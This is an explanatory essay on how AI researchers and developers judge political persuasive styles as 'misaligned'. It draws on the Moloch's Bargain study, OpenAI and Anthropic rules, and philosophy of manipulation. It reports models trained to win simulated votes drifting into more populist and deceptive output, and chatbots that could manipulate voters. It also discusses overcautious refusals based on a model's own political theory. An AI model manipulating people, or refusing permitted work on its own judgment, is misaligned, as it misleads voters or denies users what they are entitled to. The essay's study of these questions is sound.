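# Who Decides Which Persuasive Styles Count as Misaligned in Political Speech

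## What is being judged when a style of political speech is called misaligned?

The persuasive style of a political message is its tone, framing and complexity, as distinct from what it claims. Research on artificial intelligence often discusses a few such styles. Populist framing presents politics as a struggle between a good people and a corrupt elite. An emotional appeal is an attempt to persuade by arousing feelings such as fear, anger, guilt, pride or hope. Simplification presents an issue in easier words, or as having fewer causes and options than it does. Some AI researchers have begun to call styles like these "misaligned", a word for AI behaviour that departs from the goals or standards it ought to follow. Much of the disagreement is about whose goals and standards those should be.

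The question matters more as people turn to AI for political information. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election. It also cites a March 2026 poll in which 39 percent of Americans said they had used AI "at least rarely" to understand politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About 5.75 percent of the American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. If that pattern is typical, voters mostly encounter an AI's political style while asking about something other than how to vote.

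### How a label changes what a model writes

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous amount of writing. Developers turn it into a conversational assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Fine-tuning can also change the model's style. If the selected examples are speeches that voters liked, the model's later speeches will resemble them, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

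A classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as "propaganda" or "not propaganda". Traditionally, people label a large set of examples by hand and the program learns to imitate their labels. A newer method is to use a language model as the classifier, called a model judge, by asking it a question about the text. In *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, El and Zou (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check campaign statements for populism. A model judge is cheap because it needs no hand-labelled examples, but its answers depend on the wording of the question and on whatever idea of populism the model learned in training.

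A label has no effect until someone connects it to the model. One of several ways to do this is to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Metaxa and Engler describe guardrail programs, such as Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, which try to detect harmful requests and either reject them or alter the instructions that reach the model. Filtering doesn't change the underlying model, so its old behaviour returns if someone removes the filter.

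Labels can also serve as test scores. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models from six companies followed their developers' written rules. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 averaged 79 percent but did worse on some rules, including the one against political manipulation. Such a score has no direct effect, but a developer may use it to decide which version to release or what to fix next.

The deepest way to build a judgment about style into a model is through training. A developer can reward the texts that a judge approves and discard the rest, until the preference becomes part of the model. Written rules can also enter through training. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, its published description of the values and behaviour it intends for its model, plays a crucial role in training. Users can find the effects of training harder to notice than those of a filter. A filter refuses the request,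 so the user can object. An assistant that has learned to avoid populist framing just writes a milder speech, and the user may never find out that another was possible.

### One message, four styles

Suppose a candidate for county office wants to talk about a hospital. The versions below are invented, and each contains the same two facts and the same promise.

| Style | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | The county hospital closed its emergency room in March, and the nearest one is now 40 minutes away. The board gave two reasons, a shortage of nurses and rising costs. I would vote to reopen it, which means either a higher health levy or cuts to other services. |
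| Populist | The county hospital closed its emergency room in March, and the nearest one is now 40 minutes away. The insiders who run this county look after their own and forget the honest people who pay for it. I will vote to reopen it, because it belongs to you. |
| Fearful | The county hospital closed its emergency room in March, and the nearest one is now 40 minutes away. Imagine that your child can't breathe and all that road is still in front of you. I will vote to reopen it. |
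| Simplified | They shut our ER in March. The next one is 40 minutes off. I'll vote to open it again. |

A fact-checker who looked up the closure and timed the drive would reach the same verdict on all four versions. In that sense style is separate from content, though not completely. The populist version includes an accusation about motives. The accusation is vague and hard to check, but it has some factual content, because it would be a fair description of events if board members had steered money to their friends.

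The fearful version adds no facts, though it might lead a reader to overestimate how often such emergencies happen. The simplified version uses shorter words, but it also leaves out the reasons for the closure and the cost of reversing it. A writer could use short words and still give the reasons ("They ran short of nurses and money, so they shut our ER"), so researchers need to measure plain wording and missing causes separately.

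When a classifier flags one of these messages, the trigger may be an added claim, an omission or only the tone. An added claim needs evidence and an omission needs context, but it is much less clear how to address tone.

### Misaligned with what?

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of these parties at the expense of another, such as the user at society's expense or society at the user's. Calling a political style misaligned can therefore mean at least three things: that it goes against the user's wishes, the developer's rules or the public good.

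The user's wishes are the simplest standard. By that standard, the assistant fails the candidate if she asks for the populist version and gets a balanced briefing note, however good the note may be for civic life, or if she asks for the plain version and gets the populist one. Her wishes here are what she intends, not only her literal words. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision of the company's public rules for its models, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values.

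An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed a persuasive speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice, but prohibited a campaign ad that plays on the fears of young Americans about the Chinese Communist Party. The main difference was that the ad targeted a particular group. On that reading, the fearful hospital message would have been acceptable if written for the whole county, but not if written to frighten mothers under 30. OpenAI's separate usage policies also prohibited political campaigning, including generating political messages at scale, so a customer could still breach them with a speech that the model was allowed to write.

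Breaking a rule doesn't always harm the public, either. One stated aim of the 2025 document was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. That aim is understandable, but a speech can embarrass a company without hurting any voters.

The public good is the widest standard and the hardest to apply. El and Zou rely on something like it when they count populist output as misaligned partly because of its effects on trust and polarization. A rulebook settles what a developer requires, but no document settles what the public good requires. Gabriel and Keeling caution that society "is not a monolith", and their test depends on how someone interprets the word "disproportionately".

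A single speech can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the candidate asks for the populist hospital message and is delighted with it. The assistant has then done what its user wanted and stayed within the 2025 *Model Spec*, since the speech addresses a general audience. But if populist framing erodes trust in institutions that deserve it, the same speech is misaligned with the public good.

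OpenAI's 2025 text listed "misaligned goals" and "harmful instructions" as separate risks. Its example of a misaligned goal was an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. A populist speech written on request does what the user asked, so if it is a problem at all, it belongs with harmful instructions.

Refusing to write the speech can also be a failure, of the kind Gabriel and Keeling describe as favouring society at the user's expense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a related warning from the 2026 revision that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what people "really" want or what society should choose. A model that refused to write populist rhetoric purely because of its own theory of what keeps a democracy healthy would come close to doing this. If a company wrote the restriction into its public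 rules, people could at least contest it.

### Who is speaking

The same words can also deserve different treatment depending on whose speech they are. In the simplest arrangement, the candidate writes the populist message herself and posts it on a platform, where an AI system decides whether it stays up. "Misaligned" describes AI behaviour, so the term cannot apply to her, but it can apply to the moderating system, for instance if it removes posts that the platform's own rules permit. Removing the post would limit a citizen's freedom to speak and other people's freedom to hear her, so the platform needs a strong reason to remove it for its style alone.

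When the candidate asks an AI to write the message, she still chooses to deliver it and answers for it to the voters. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) calls such writing a performative assertion, one that both parties know is not a direct expression of the AI's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is therefore not a lie, even when it departs from the model's considered views. Anthropic uses separate principles on harm to decide whether the model should help. Those principles generally hold unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, and treat direct harm as worse than harm that occurs through another person's free choice. Anthropic illustrates the second distinction by comparing a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class to someone who later breaks into one.

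This reasoning has a gap when applied to political speech, because the candidate knows that the text is performative, but the voter who hears it was not part of that understanding. On the other hand, voters have long listened to speeches by hired writers, and they know that a candidate is trying to win them over. AI mostly adds volume. One campaign can now produce thousands of variants for very little money, which may be why OpenAI's usage policies singled out messaging at scale.

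The case is different when an AI argues with a voter in its own voice. A resident might ask a chatbot why the emergency room closed, and the chatbot might reply that insiders look after their own. No candidate is making that claim, and the resident wanted an explanation rather than a stump speech. Anthropic applies its honesty standards in full here. The model may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not manipulate, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation means. One reason Anthropic gives is that a single model talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

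OpenAI's 2025 rules restricted tailored political persuasion even when a voter asked for it. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is leaning toward Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The approved reply offers relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but declines to tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that if the model complied, anyone could get around the ban on targeting by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the 2026 revision, the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

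### Two ways to get it wrong

Calling a style of political speech misaligned risks suppressing legitimate speech, but refusing to call any style misaligned risks letting people be misled. Metaxa and Engler cite evidence of both problems. In a late 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten leading models affirmed false news claims 35 percent of the time. One of their own projects found that language models used for moderation were more likely to wrongly suppress speech about identity, such as disability-related posts flagged as a self-harm risk. These findings concern facts and topics. Voters misled by tone are harder to count because there is no false sentence to identify.

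Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 campaign messages, 50 would mislead a reasonable voter. A classifier that catches 45 of those but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 950 flags 140 messages in total, and 95 of them, about two in three, are legitimate. A more lenient setting might wrongly flag only 19 messages but catch only 25 of the misleading ones, so the other 25 would reach voters. The example makes the classifier look too good because it assumes that everyone agrees on which 50 messages mislead, which is what people dispute when they judge style.

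How serious each error is depends on who is speaking. Taking down a post silences a person. Declining to draft a post for a candidate is less serious, since she can still write it herself, although it puts her at a disadvantage if her opponent's assistant will draft one. A chatbot that avoids populist framing in its own voice silences nobody, provided that it will still explain fairly what populists believe and why. The danger of misleading people is generally greater in a private conversation with a chatbot than in a public speech, because rivals and reporters can answer the speech but cannot hear the conversation. The case for a strict standard of style is therefore strongest when the AI speaks for itself and weakest when a citizen speaks.

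## Why did one AI study count populist language as misalignment?

El and Zou, two researchers at Stanford University, studied what happens to language models trained to please an audience. In the political part of their study, models wrote speeches for candidates and learned from the reactions of simulated voters. Training for votes made the speeches somewhat more populist, which the researchers counted as misalignment. The experiment showed the increase in populism, but calling it misalignment is a judgment about political speech that needs separate support. Parallel experiments on sales pitches and social media posts also produced more deceptive or unsafe text in most cases. The researchers named the general pattern Moloch's Bargain, meaning that models become more competitive but less aligned.

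### The simulated election

The candidates were real, and their biographies came from CampaignView, a database of text from campaign websites. Porter, Case and Treul (2025) report in *CampaignView, a database of policy platforms and biographical narratives for congressional candidates* that the database covers 5,228 people who ran for the US House of Representatives between 2018 and 2022, or 86.9 percent of the major-party candidates on the ballot.

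El and Zou gave these biographies to two freely downloadable models, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Both are small for language models, with about 8 billion parameters each. The researchers told each model to write a one-paragraph campaign speech and stay faithful to the biography "while making it as compelling as possible".

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated all 20 voters, using a short personal profile for each. The profiles came from *PRODIGy* (Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023), a dataset built from film scripts to help chatbots stay in character, so every voter was a film character. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas, loves her dog Toto and has to get back to her aunt and uncle. Another was the embittered British actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*, and neither character's profile contains a political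 opinion.

To train the model, the researchers had it write competing speeches. Each of the 20 characters picked a favourite, and the majority decided the winner. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on only the winning speeches. In the other, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments voters had made about the speeches while choosing. These comments can reveal what a voter liked or disliked about a speech, which a vote alone can't.

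The trained model then competed against its untrained version for the simulated voters' support. GPT-4o, acting as judge, checked both models' speeches for populist language and for what El and Zou called disinformation.

The researchers told GPT-4o mini that two candidates were running, but in their published example, the competing speeches all describe the same person. If the rest of the experiment worked the same way, the voters were choosing between wordings, not parties or policies, which makes the election a fairly clean test of style.

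### A small rise and a larger percentage

GPT-4o detected populist language in 26.69 percent of the untrained Qwen's speeches and in 30.01 percent after rejection fine-tuning, a rise of 3.3 percentage points, or 12.5 percent in relative terms. The table gives the results for both models with the film-character voters.

| Model and training method | Share of votes against the untrained model | Populist speeches before training | Populist speeches after training | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
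|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.69% | 30.01% | +3.3 | +12.5% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 26.69% | 29.87% | +3.2 | +11.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 23.02% | 24.45% | +1.4 | +6.2% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +2.0 | +8.5% |

Relative changes make small increases in rare things look large. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of "disinformation" rose from 5.70 to 6.97 percent, which is 1.3 percentage points but a relative increase of 22.3 percent. That relative increase was almost twice the one for populism, even though the number of populist speeches rose by more than twice as much.

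In the study's abstract, El and Zou write that a 4.9 percent gain in vote share "coincides with" 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. The vote gain is in percentage points above an even split, while the other two figures are relative changes.

The three numbers don't come from the same model, either. The increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The 4.9 appears to be Llama's gain with text feedback, but Llama's populist language rose by 8.5 percent, not 12.5. Qwen also gained 4.9 points in one other condition, with a different set of simulated voters, but its disinformation and populism figures don't match there. The version of the abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, combines the same three numbers.

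The problem remains when the numbers are paired correctly. Qwen became more populist than Llama and won fewer extra votes, so it gained less for its added populism than the abstract suggests. But the correct pairs weaken the impression that a given amount of populism produces a given number of votes.

The percentages are also reported more precisely than the experiment justifies. When the linguist Mark Liberman posted El and Zou's abstract on the blog Language Log in October 2025, one commenter mocked the "spurious precision" of the percentages, and another questioned whether the estimates deserved a decimal place. The objection is fair, because three runs of Qwen after rejection fine-tuning gave populism rates of 31.35, 29.49 and 29.20 percent. Relative to the untrained model's average, those are increases of about 9 to 17 percent.

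### What GPT-4o was looking for

To measure populism, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether each speech used "charged populist language". They gave three examples: "take back", "fight for the people" and "the system is broken".

None of the three phrases mentions an elite. A candidate who promises to fight for the people of her district may only be promising to work hard, and "the system is broken" could be a complaint about the backlog in immigration courts. But the hospital message about insiders who "look after their own" sets honest people against a corrupt elite without using any of the phrases. GPT-4o might flag it anyway, since language models can generalise from examples. Still, the question emphasises vocabulary and heated tone more than the opposition between people and elite that defines populist framing.

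Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o flagged about a quarter of the speeches as populist before either model was trained to win votes. Some of that language may have come from the candidates. The study reprints the biography of David Kustoff, a congressman from Tennessee, which describes him as a former US attorney who fought public corruption and "stands ready to challenge the way things are done in Washington". A speech faithful to the biography would probably include that promise, and GPT-4o could reasonably count it as populist.

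El and Zou checked the judge, GPT-4o, by labelling 20 speeches by hand. Its labels matched theirs on 18. It flagged all ten of the speeches they considered populist and two of the ten they did not. Such false alarms matter a lot when most speeches are not populist.

If GPT-4o wrongly flagged a fifth of all the non-populist speeches in the experiment and missed none of the populist ones, the true rate for Qwen would be about 8 percent before rejection fine-tuning and 13 percent after it, instead of 27 and 30. Populism would be much less common overall, but it would have grown by about half. Two mistakes in ten is far too small a sample to justify using this correction, but the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on an error rate that nobody has measured well.

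The hand check tests only whether GPT-4o applies the label as the two researchers would. It can't show that their label is the right one, or that a Republican and a Democrat would apply it to the same speeches.

### The "radical progressive left"

The study's example of rising populism shows how broadly the label can apply. The untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After rejection fine-tuning, the speech promised to stand strong against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The speech from the model trained with text feedback contained the same accusation. El and Zou describe the change as a move into the "us versus them" opposition central to populism.

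The trained versions are more hostile, but the radical left is a political opponent, and a speaker can attack an opponent without claiming that a corrupt elite has betrayed the people. The line as printed is a partisan attack, though it would fit the people-versus-elite definition if the candidate went on to say that progressives controlled the courts and universities and used them against ordinary citizens. If "us versus them" is enough to make a speech populist, then a Democrat who warns of "the extreme right's assault on our democracy" is also a populist, as is nearly everyone else who campaigns against the other party.

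It also matters where the phrase came from. The study prints the three speeches but not the biography they were based on. Two separately trained copies of the model produced the same seven words, from "radical" to "Constitution", which suggests they copied them from the candidate's website. If so, the trained models represented the candidate more accurately than the untrained one, which left out whom he was defending the Constitution against. If the phrase was not on the website, the models invented an accusation and attributed it to him, and he would have good reason to object, regardless of anyone's view of populism.

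El and Zou could have separated these possibilities by asking the judge whether each speech contained populist language that the biography did not. They already compared each speech with its source when they tested for disinformation. An increase in added populist language would mean that training had changed the candidate's message, while no change would mean that the models had only learned which of the candidate's own lines to repeat.

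Published criticism of the populism test is hard to find. Readers have discussed the study's percentages, simulated audience and title, but have said little about the wording of the test's question.

### The reasons for calling it misalignment

El and Zou defend their choice in a passage headed "On Populism". They argue that populist rhetoric oversimplifies complex issues, erodes trust in institutions and deepens polarization. They concede that populism can reflect real public sentiment.

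All three reasons concern effects on society, so they appeal to the public good rather than the wishes of the candidate or the developer. The experiment could not test any of them, because it recorded which phrases the speeches contained, but not whether the speeches left out important causes or made readers trust institutions less or dislike their opponents more. Political scientists have studied such effects directly, and the case for calling populist language misaligned depends on their evidence.

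Whether a loss of trust is harmful also depends on whether the institutions deserved that trust. According to his biography, Kustoff oversaw most of the trials that sent Senator John Ford and 12 other defendants to federal prison. A speech about a broken system might lower trust in government, but where prosecutors have just convicted a group of officials, lower trust could be sensible. Some populist speeches oversimplify, but so do many others, because any one-paragraph speech has to leave out most of an issue.

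The study's other tests have a firmer basis. For sales pitches, the researchers relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices in the United States. For disinformation, they could point to their instruction to stay faithful to the biography. Neither basis applies to populism. A model can describe a candidate accurately and still use populist language, so a rise in populism doesn't by itself mean that the model disobeyed. El and Zou write in the abstract that misaligned behaviour emerged even though they told the models to remain truthful and grounded. That description fits invented statistics, but a populist slogan may be consistent with both instructions.

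Even the disinformation test doesn't quite match its name. GPT-4o had to flag any number or quantitative claim that the prompt did not explicitly contain. A speech stating that Kustoff's trials sent 13 defendants to prison would fail, because the biography says "Senator John Ford and 12 other defendants" without giving the total, but a speech that invented a medal for bravery would pass, because that lie contains no number. "Unsupported numbers" would be a more accurate label, especially since "disinformation" usually means deliberate deceit.

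The concession about public sentiment deserves more than a passing remark, because candidates in a democracy are supposed to respond to what voters want. If a model learns that voters are angry at an institution and writes a speech about it, the result could be called misalignment or representation, depending on what one thinks elections are for. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that whoever defines the "intentions and values" in alignment determines what the resulting system serves. A Language Log commenter who was new to this use of "alignment" guessed that it meant something like goodness, and he liked the term because it implied that "others may sensibly judge what you find good to be bad".

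### Would real voters reward the same speeches?

In this experiment, "public sentiment" meant the votes GPT-4o mini cast while playing 20 film characters. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of so few simulated people "a significant limitation". Adding more characters would help only a little if one model still played them all, because their votes would not be independent in the way that different people's votes are. Any preference GPT-4o mini has for stirring language could affect every vote.

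The researchers tested real people's reactions to product descriptions, but no human voters took part in the election experiment. They showed pairs of descriptions to two groups of participants, and 19 in each group passed the attention checks. These participants favoured the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), which is useful evidence that a simulated audience can predict human preferences to some degree. The result is less certain than the published significance level implies, because the statistical test treated every choice as independent although each person made up to 25. People who find a product description appealing may also react quite differently to a politician, especially one from a party they oppose.

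El and Zou also repeated the election with a second simulated audience, for which GPT-4o mini received only each person's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The researchers drew these details at random with equal probability, so this audience was no closer to the actual electorate than the first. Ages ranged from 16 to 70, so it included people too young to vote and excluded everyone over 70.

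Populist language rose more with this audience, by 19.3 percent on average compared with 9.8 percent for the film characters. Disinformation did not change on average, though it had risen by 25.4 percent with the film characters. In one case, the two measures moved in opposite directions. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's speeches that used populist language rose from 23.92 to 29.79 percent, while its rate of unsupported numbers fell from 6.58 to 5.79 percent.

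In that case, a model became more populist and slightly more careful with numbers at the same time, so a company cannot treat populist language as a reliable warning sign of dishonesty. A judge that penalised populism would have marked the model down for its tone even though its accuracy, on the study's own measure, improved.

The untrained Qwen's populism rate was 26.69 percent in one audience's set of results and 23.92 percent in the second audience's. The rates should have been the same, because an untrained model has not learned from any voters. The 2.8-point gap is almost as large as the 3.3-point rise after training. It is unexplained, though the two sets may have used different candidates. The comparison before and after training still holds within each set, but a difference of two or three points between separate experiments may mean very little.

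### What the pressure to win did to the speeches

Despite its problems, the study consistently found that training for votes increased what GPT-4o, the judge, called populist language. GPT-4o may have been detecting populism in the strict sense, partisan attack or simply more heated language. The study tested eight combinations of model, training method and audience, with three runs of each. In all eight, every run of the trained model contained more of this language than any run of the untrained one.

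The experiment doesn't establish that populist language won the votes. Llama gained more votes than Qwen while its populism rose less, and Qwen did slightly better with text feedback than with rejection fine-tuning, even though its text-feedback speeches were slightly less populist. El and Zou's chart shows success and misalignment rising together, but they describe its cases as "cherry-picked". A direct test would compare how voters respond to the same speech with and without the populist lines.

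No one asked for this change. The instructions mentioned faithfulness and persuasion but not populism, and the models learned only from the simulated voters' choices and, under text feedback, their comments. Human campaigns respond to a similar pressure when they test slogans and keep the ones that work, but a speechwriter knows when she adds an attack on the elite. A campaign that trains a model this way might get such attacks without ever deciding to use them. Training would also be cheap, since one run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. The researchers got election results only for the two downloadable models, because OpenAI's service blocked fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini on the campaign text.

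This suggests a better basis for the word "misaligned" than the one El and Zou chose. A candidate who wanted a plain speech and received a populist one can object without relying on any theory of democracy. Researchers could test for this kind of misalignment by showing candidates the speeches from before and after training and asking which they would be willing to give. Some would pick the populist version, and for them the training would have worked as intended.

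## When does persuasion become manipulation?

A candidate who gets exactly the speech she wanted has no complaint against the model that wrote it, but her listeners might have one. A speech that wrongs people by how it influences them, whatever it argues for, is usually called manipulative. Philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable choice, and from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can weigh. They disagree about which influences between these two are manipulative, and why.

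Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most proposed definitions of manipulation into three groups, based on whether it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. A more recent proposal focuses on the manipulator's indifference to the listener's reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws on several of these ideas to define what it tests for.

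An invented example shows how far the accounts differ. A river town is about to vote on a tax to pay for a new flood wall, and the campaign in favour sends every household this leaflet:

> Picture brown water coming up your stairs at three in the morning, with your children asleep. Our river wall is 60 years old. Each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that the water comes over it. Vote yes on the new wall.

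The town's engineers estimated the risk at 1 in 50, so the leaflet is accurate. An exaggerated version is identical except that it gives the risk as 1 in 5. Someone who had only the two leaflets could not tell which was wrong.

### Getting around reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, wrote that on the dominant view, a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. Literal bypassing would be something like a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that changed what people bought without their thinking about it. Hardly any political speech works that way. A resident who reads either leaflet thinks about the stairs and the river before making up her mind, so neither leaflet would count as manipulation if the term required literal bypassing. Nor would guilt trips and most other everyday manipulation.

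A looser version treats every non-rational influence as manipulative. Both leaflets then count as manipulative, because the picture of water on the stairs is not evidence about the river. So do graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia says it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. But if emotional appeals can sometimes count as reasons, the account has to explain which ones do, and that is close to the question it was meant to answer.

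The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a compromise in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Deciding what is sufficient requires a value judgment. Anne Barnhill, in a chapter of a 2022 book edited by Jongepier and Klenk, notes that campaign speeches and advertisements often arouse fear or hope without offering any argument, and asks how much deliberation the setting requires. The flood leaflet doesn't mention what the wall would cost. That may be acceptable if the town also sends every voter an official guide that states the cost, and less so if the leaflet is all that most people will read.

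Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, shift the test from rationality to awareness, defining manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly and the decision remains his. If other friends secretly plan to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he worries about his weight and will see them, they manipulate him, even though the articles are accurate and he ends up doing what he thought he should.

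By this test, the accurate leaflet is fine because any resident can see who sent it and why it mentions her children. The exaggerated one is manipulative if the campaign knows the real figure, because the campaign is then hiding the true risk. Even with the same wording, the accurate leaflet would be manipulative if a construction company had secretly paid for it, or if the campaign had sent it only to parents whose browsing history suggested they were anxious.

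The best-known counterexample to the hidden-influence account is the open guilt trip. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from Barnhill's earlier work. Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. Mike hides nothing, but many people would say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that someone in Janice's position was either coerced or moved by bad reasons. Klenk's further objection is harder to answer. If an influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, then whether Mike manipulated Janice depends on how alert she was, and she bears some of the blame. In politics, the hidden-influence account would also not count many crude fear appeals as manipulation, since voters usually know that a campaign is trying to frighten them.

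### Trickery

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and an emotion should suit the situation. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

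This account leads to the most natural verdicts on the flood leaflets. The accurate leaflet isn't manipulative, because the fear it arouses suits the danger. The exaggerated one produces a false belief and too much fear, so it is manipulative, provided the campaign knew it was exaggerating. Barnhill sees it as a strength of the account that it separates fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones, and uses a political advertisement about job losses as an example.

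Even with the right number, it is hard to say how much fear is appropriate, because engineers can't calculate that from the risk. If the risk stays at 1 in 50 a year, the chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is about 45 percent. A leaflet that warned of "nearly even odds before you pay off the house" would be as accurate as the original and much more alarming.

Another difficulty is whose norms apply. Noggle's 1996 account used the speaker's own. Under that account, a campaign that misread the engineers' report and believed the 1 in 5 figure would spread a false alarm without manipulating anyone. Noggle accepted that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fear is justified would likewise not be manipulating the people he frightens. Barnhill applies the point to a 2018 advertisement by President Trump's political team, which combined footage of Central American migrants travelling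 towards the US border with clips of a Mexican immigrant, in the country illegally, who had killed two police officers. Many commentators called the advertisement racist, but on Noggle's account it was manipulative only if its makers did not think the fear was appropriate.

Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the listener's fear must fit the facts. This standard doesn't excuse sincere bigots, but someone has to decide which fears fit the facts, and candidates often fight elections over that question. Barnhill's own 2014 definition adds that the lapse is typically, or probably in the circumstances, against the target's self-interest. A judge of the flood leaflet might then have to ask where each reader lives, because a false alarm could lead a resident on the hill to pay for a wall she doesn't need.

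True messages raise a similar problem. In 2012, Barack Obama's campaign built a database of persuadable voters and sent them information about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Even if every message was true and informative, as Barnhill supposes for the sake of argument, the voters would have had a partial picture, tilted towards the positions they already liked. Whether their beliefs fell short of an ideal depends on how broadly informed a voter ought to be. Voters with little time for politics may have learned more from those messages than from a complete manifesto.

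Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves some cases out. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone until they give in has manipulated them without deceiving them.

### Pressure

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail fit better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. In an early version of this idea from medical ethics, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but she is intimidated and agrees to take it.

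Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without pressuring him, so manipulation does not always involve pressure. Most defenders of the pressure account therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Some philosophers hold that either pressure or trickery is sufficient. This view covers more cases than either criterion alone, but it leaves open what the two have in common.

Neither flood leaflet applies pressure in this sense, since the campaign does nothing to residents who vote no. A leaflet would apply pressure if it promised to publish the names of households that refused to sign a petition for the wall, even if it stated the risk correctly and in dry prose.

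### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the speaker chooses a method of influence. A speaker acts manipulatively when he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he changed the word to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

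On this account, the accurate leaflet could be innocent or manipulative, depending on why the campaign manager chose the picture of the flooded stairs. It is innocent if she chose it to show residents what a flood would mean for them, and manipulative if she chose it because it scored best among a dozen drafts and would have used an irrelevant picture if that had scored better. The exaggerated leaflet is manipulative if she knew the figure was false and didn't care, but not if she made an honest mistake while trying to inform people.

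The friends who secretly shared articles about alcohol are a good counterexample. If they chose the articles because they gave real reasons not to drink, the friends were not indifferent, so Klenk's definition doesn't count them as manipulators, even though they plotted. The definition also counts as manipulation many things that most people would not condemn, such as parents steering small children who can't yet follow an explanation. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. The drawback is that finding manipulation in a political message would not show that anyone had done wrong.

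Klenk's account suits machines better than most. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Such a program may not have human intentions, but its designers can still have failed to care how it influences people. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning fits this description closely, because it kept the speeches that won simulated votes without checking whether they gave the voters any reasons. On Klenk's account, a campaign that used such a method on real voters without checking why the speeches worked would be manipulating them, even if the winning style were plain and calm.

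### Is a frightening picture a reason?

Much of the disagreement about the leaflets is over whether the flooded stairs contribute anything to the case for the wall. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people should change their minds through "the unforced force of the better argument". *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) uses this phrase to separate legitimate from manipulative persuasion by chatbots. In Habermas's ideal discussion, everyone takes part as an equal and can challenge any claim. His standard clearly rules out threats and bribes. It may not rule out a vivid picture, but it requires the campaign to show that the picture helps residents understand the risk and doesn't just make them more willing to vote yes.

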